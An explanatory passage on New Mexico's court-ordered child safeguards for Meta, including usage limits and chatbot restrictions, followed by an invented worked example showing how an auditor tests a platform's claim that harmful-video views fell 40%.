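New Mexico stayed out of the settlement because it had already won in court. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, comparing children's psychological harm to pollution from a factory. Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, restrictions on AI chatbots, and warnings on the apps. The changes are to last five years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing* (2026). There was no deadline for introducing them, and Meta said it would appeal.

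The order's time limit is looser than the settlement's, at about three hours a day instead of two, and because it is a monthly total, it allows nine hours a day for ten days. In other respects the order is stronger. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the settlement lacked the order's ban on sexualised chatbot conversations with minors and its safeguards against adults who target children in private messages (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

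Lawrence said the judge declined New Mexico's request for structural changes for fear of disrupting the market, after hearing that they would harm competition. Lawrence expects that argument to be harder to make now that Meta has agreed to restrictions it wants the whole industry to adopt. Federal privacy law also prevented the court from making Meta collect personal data from children under 13 to check their age. The gap in oversight matters more for measurement. Swift (2026) cites the auditor as an example of enforcement that the other states negotiated and New Mexico couldn't get.

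### "Harmful views fell 40%"

In this invented example, a company announces that teenagers' views of harmful weight-loss videos fell by 40% in six months, and an auditor obtains the figures below. For simplicity, we assume that every video the classifier flags is harmful.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of flagged videos | 10 million | 6 million | −40% |
| Share of harmful views the classifier catches | 90% | 60% | |
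| Actual harmful views | 11.1 million | 10 million | −10% |
| All views by teenagers | 1,000 million | 800 million | −20% |
| Harmful share of all views | 1.11% | 1.25% | +12.5% |
| Harmful views by the most exposed 5% | 5.5 million | 6 million | +9% |

The auditor first applies one definition of harmful content to both periods. If the company had stopped counting before-and-after clips as harmful in March, part of the reported fall would come from the narrower definition.

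*How much does the classifier miss?* Creators have learned to disguise their videos, so the classifier now catches 60% of harmful views instead of 90%. Dividing the flagged views (10 million before, 6 million after) by those rates gives 11.1 million harmful views before and 10 million after, an actual fall of 10%.

A platform can report a drop in harmful videos as a count or as a share of all views, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose teenagers spend less time in the app, perhaps because of a new daily limit, and their total views fall by 20%. They see fewer harmful videos overall, but the feed has got worse because those videos now make up more of it. The company can claim some credit for the limit but none for the ranking.

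Judging whether a platform has reduced harm requires knowing whose views of harmful videos fell. The most exposed 5% of teenagers saw 9% more harmful videos, while everyone else saw 29% fewer. If harm rises steeply with exposure, total harm may have increased.

The first period included January, when many people start diets, so harmful views might have fallen afterwards even without the new ranking. Actual harmful views fell by 10% under the new ranking, but they also fell by 8% in a holdout group that kept the old one. The new ranking therefore reduced them by only about 2% (0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.98).

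The table can't show whether anyone is healthier. To find out, the company would need survey results from both groups, including people who left the app, and a separate trial with volunteers who have had an eating disorder.

A claim that outsiders could check would be longer and probably less impressive. For example, a company might report that, compared with a group held out from the change for 12 months, teenagers saw 12% fewer videos that human reviewers judged to promote extreme dieting (95% interval 9% to 15%), that the most exposed 5% saw 20% fewer, and that body satisfaction in a survey changed by 0.01 standard deviations (−0.01 to 0.03). It would also publish its definition of promoting extreme dieting, the reviewers' error rates and the survey's response rate.
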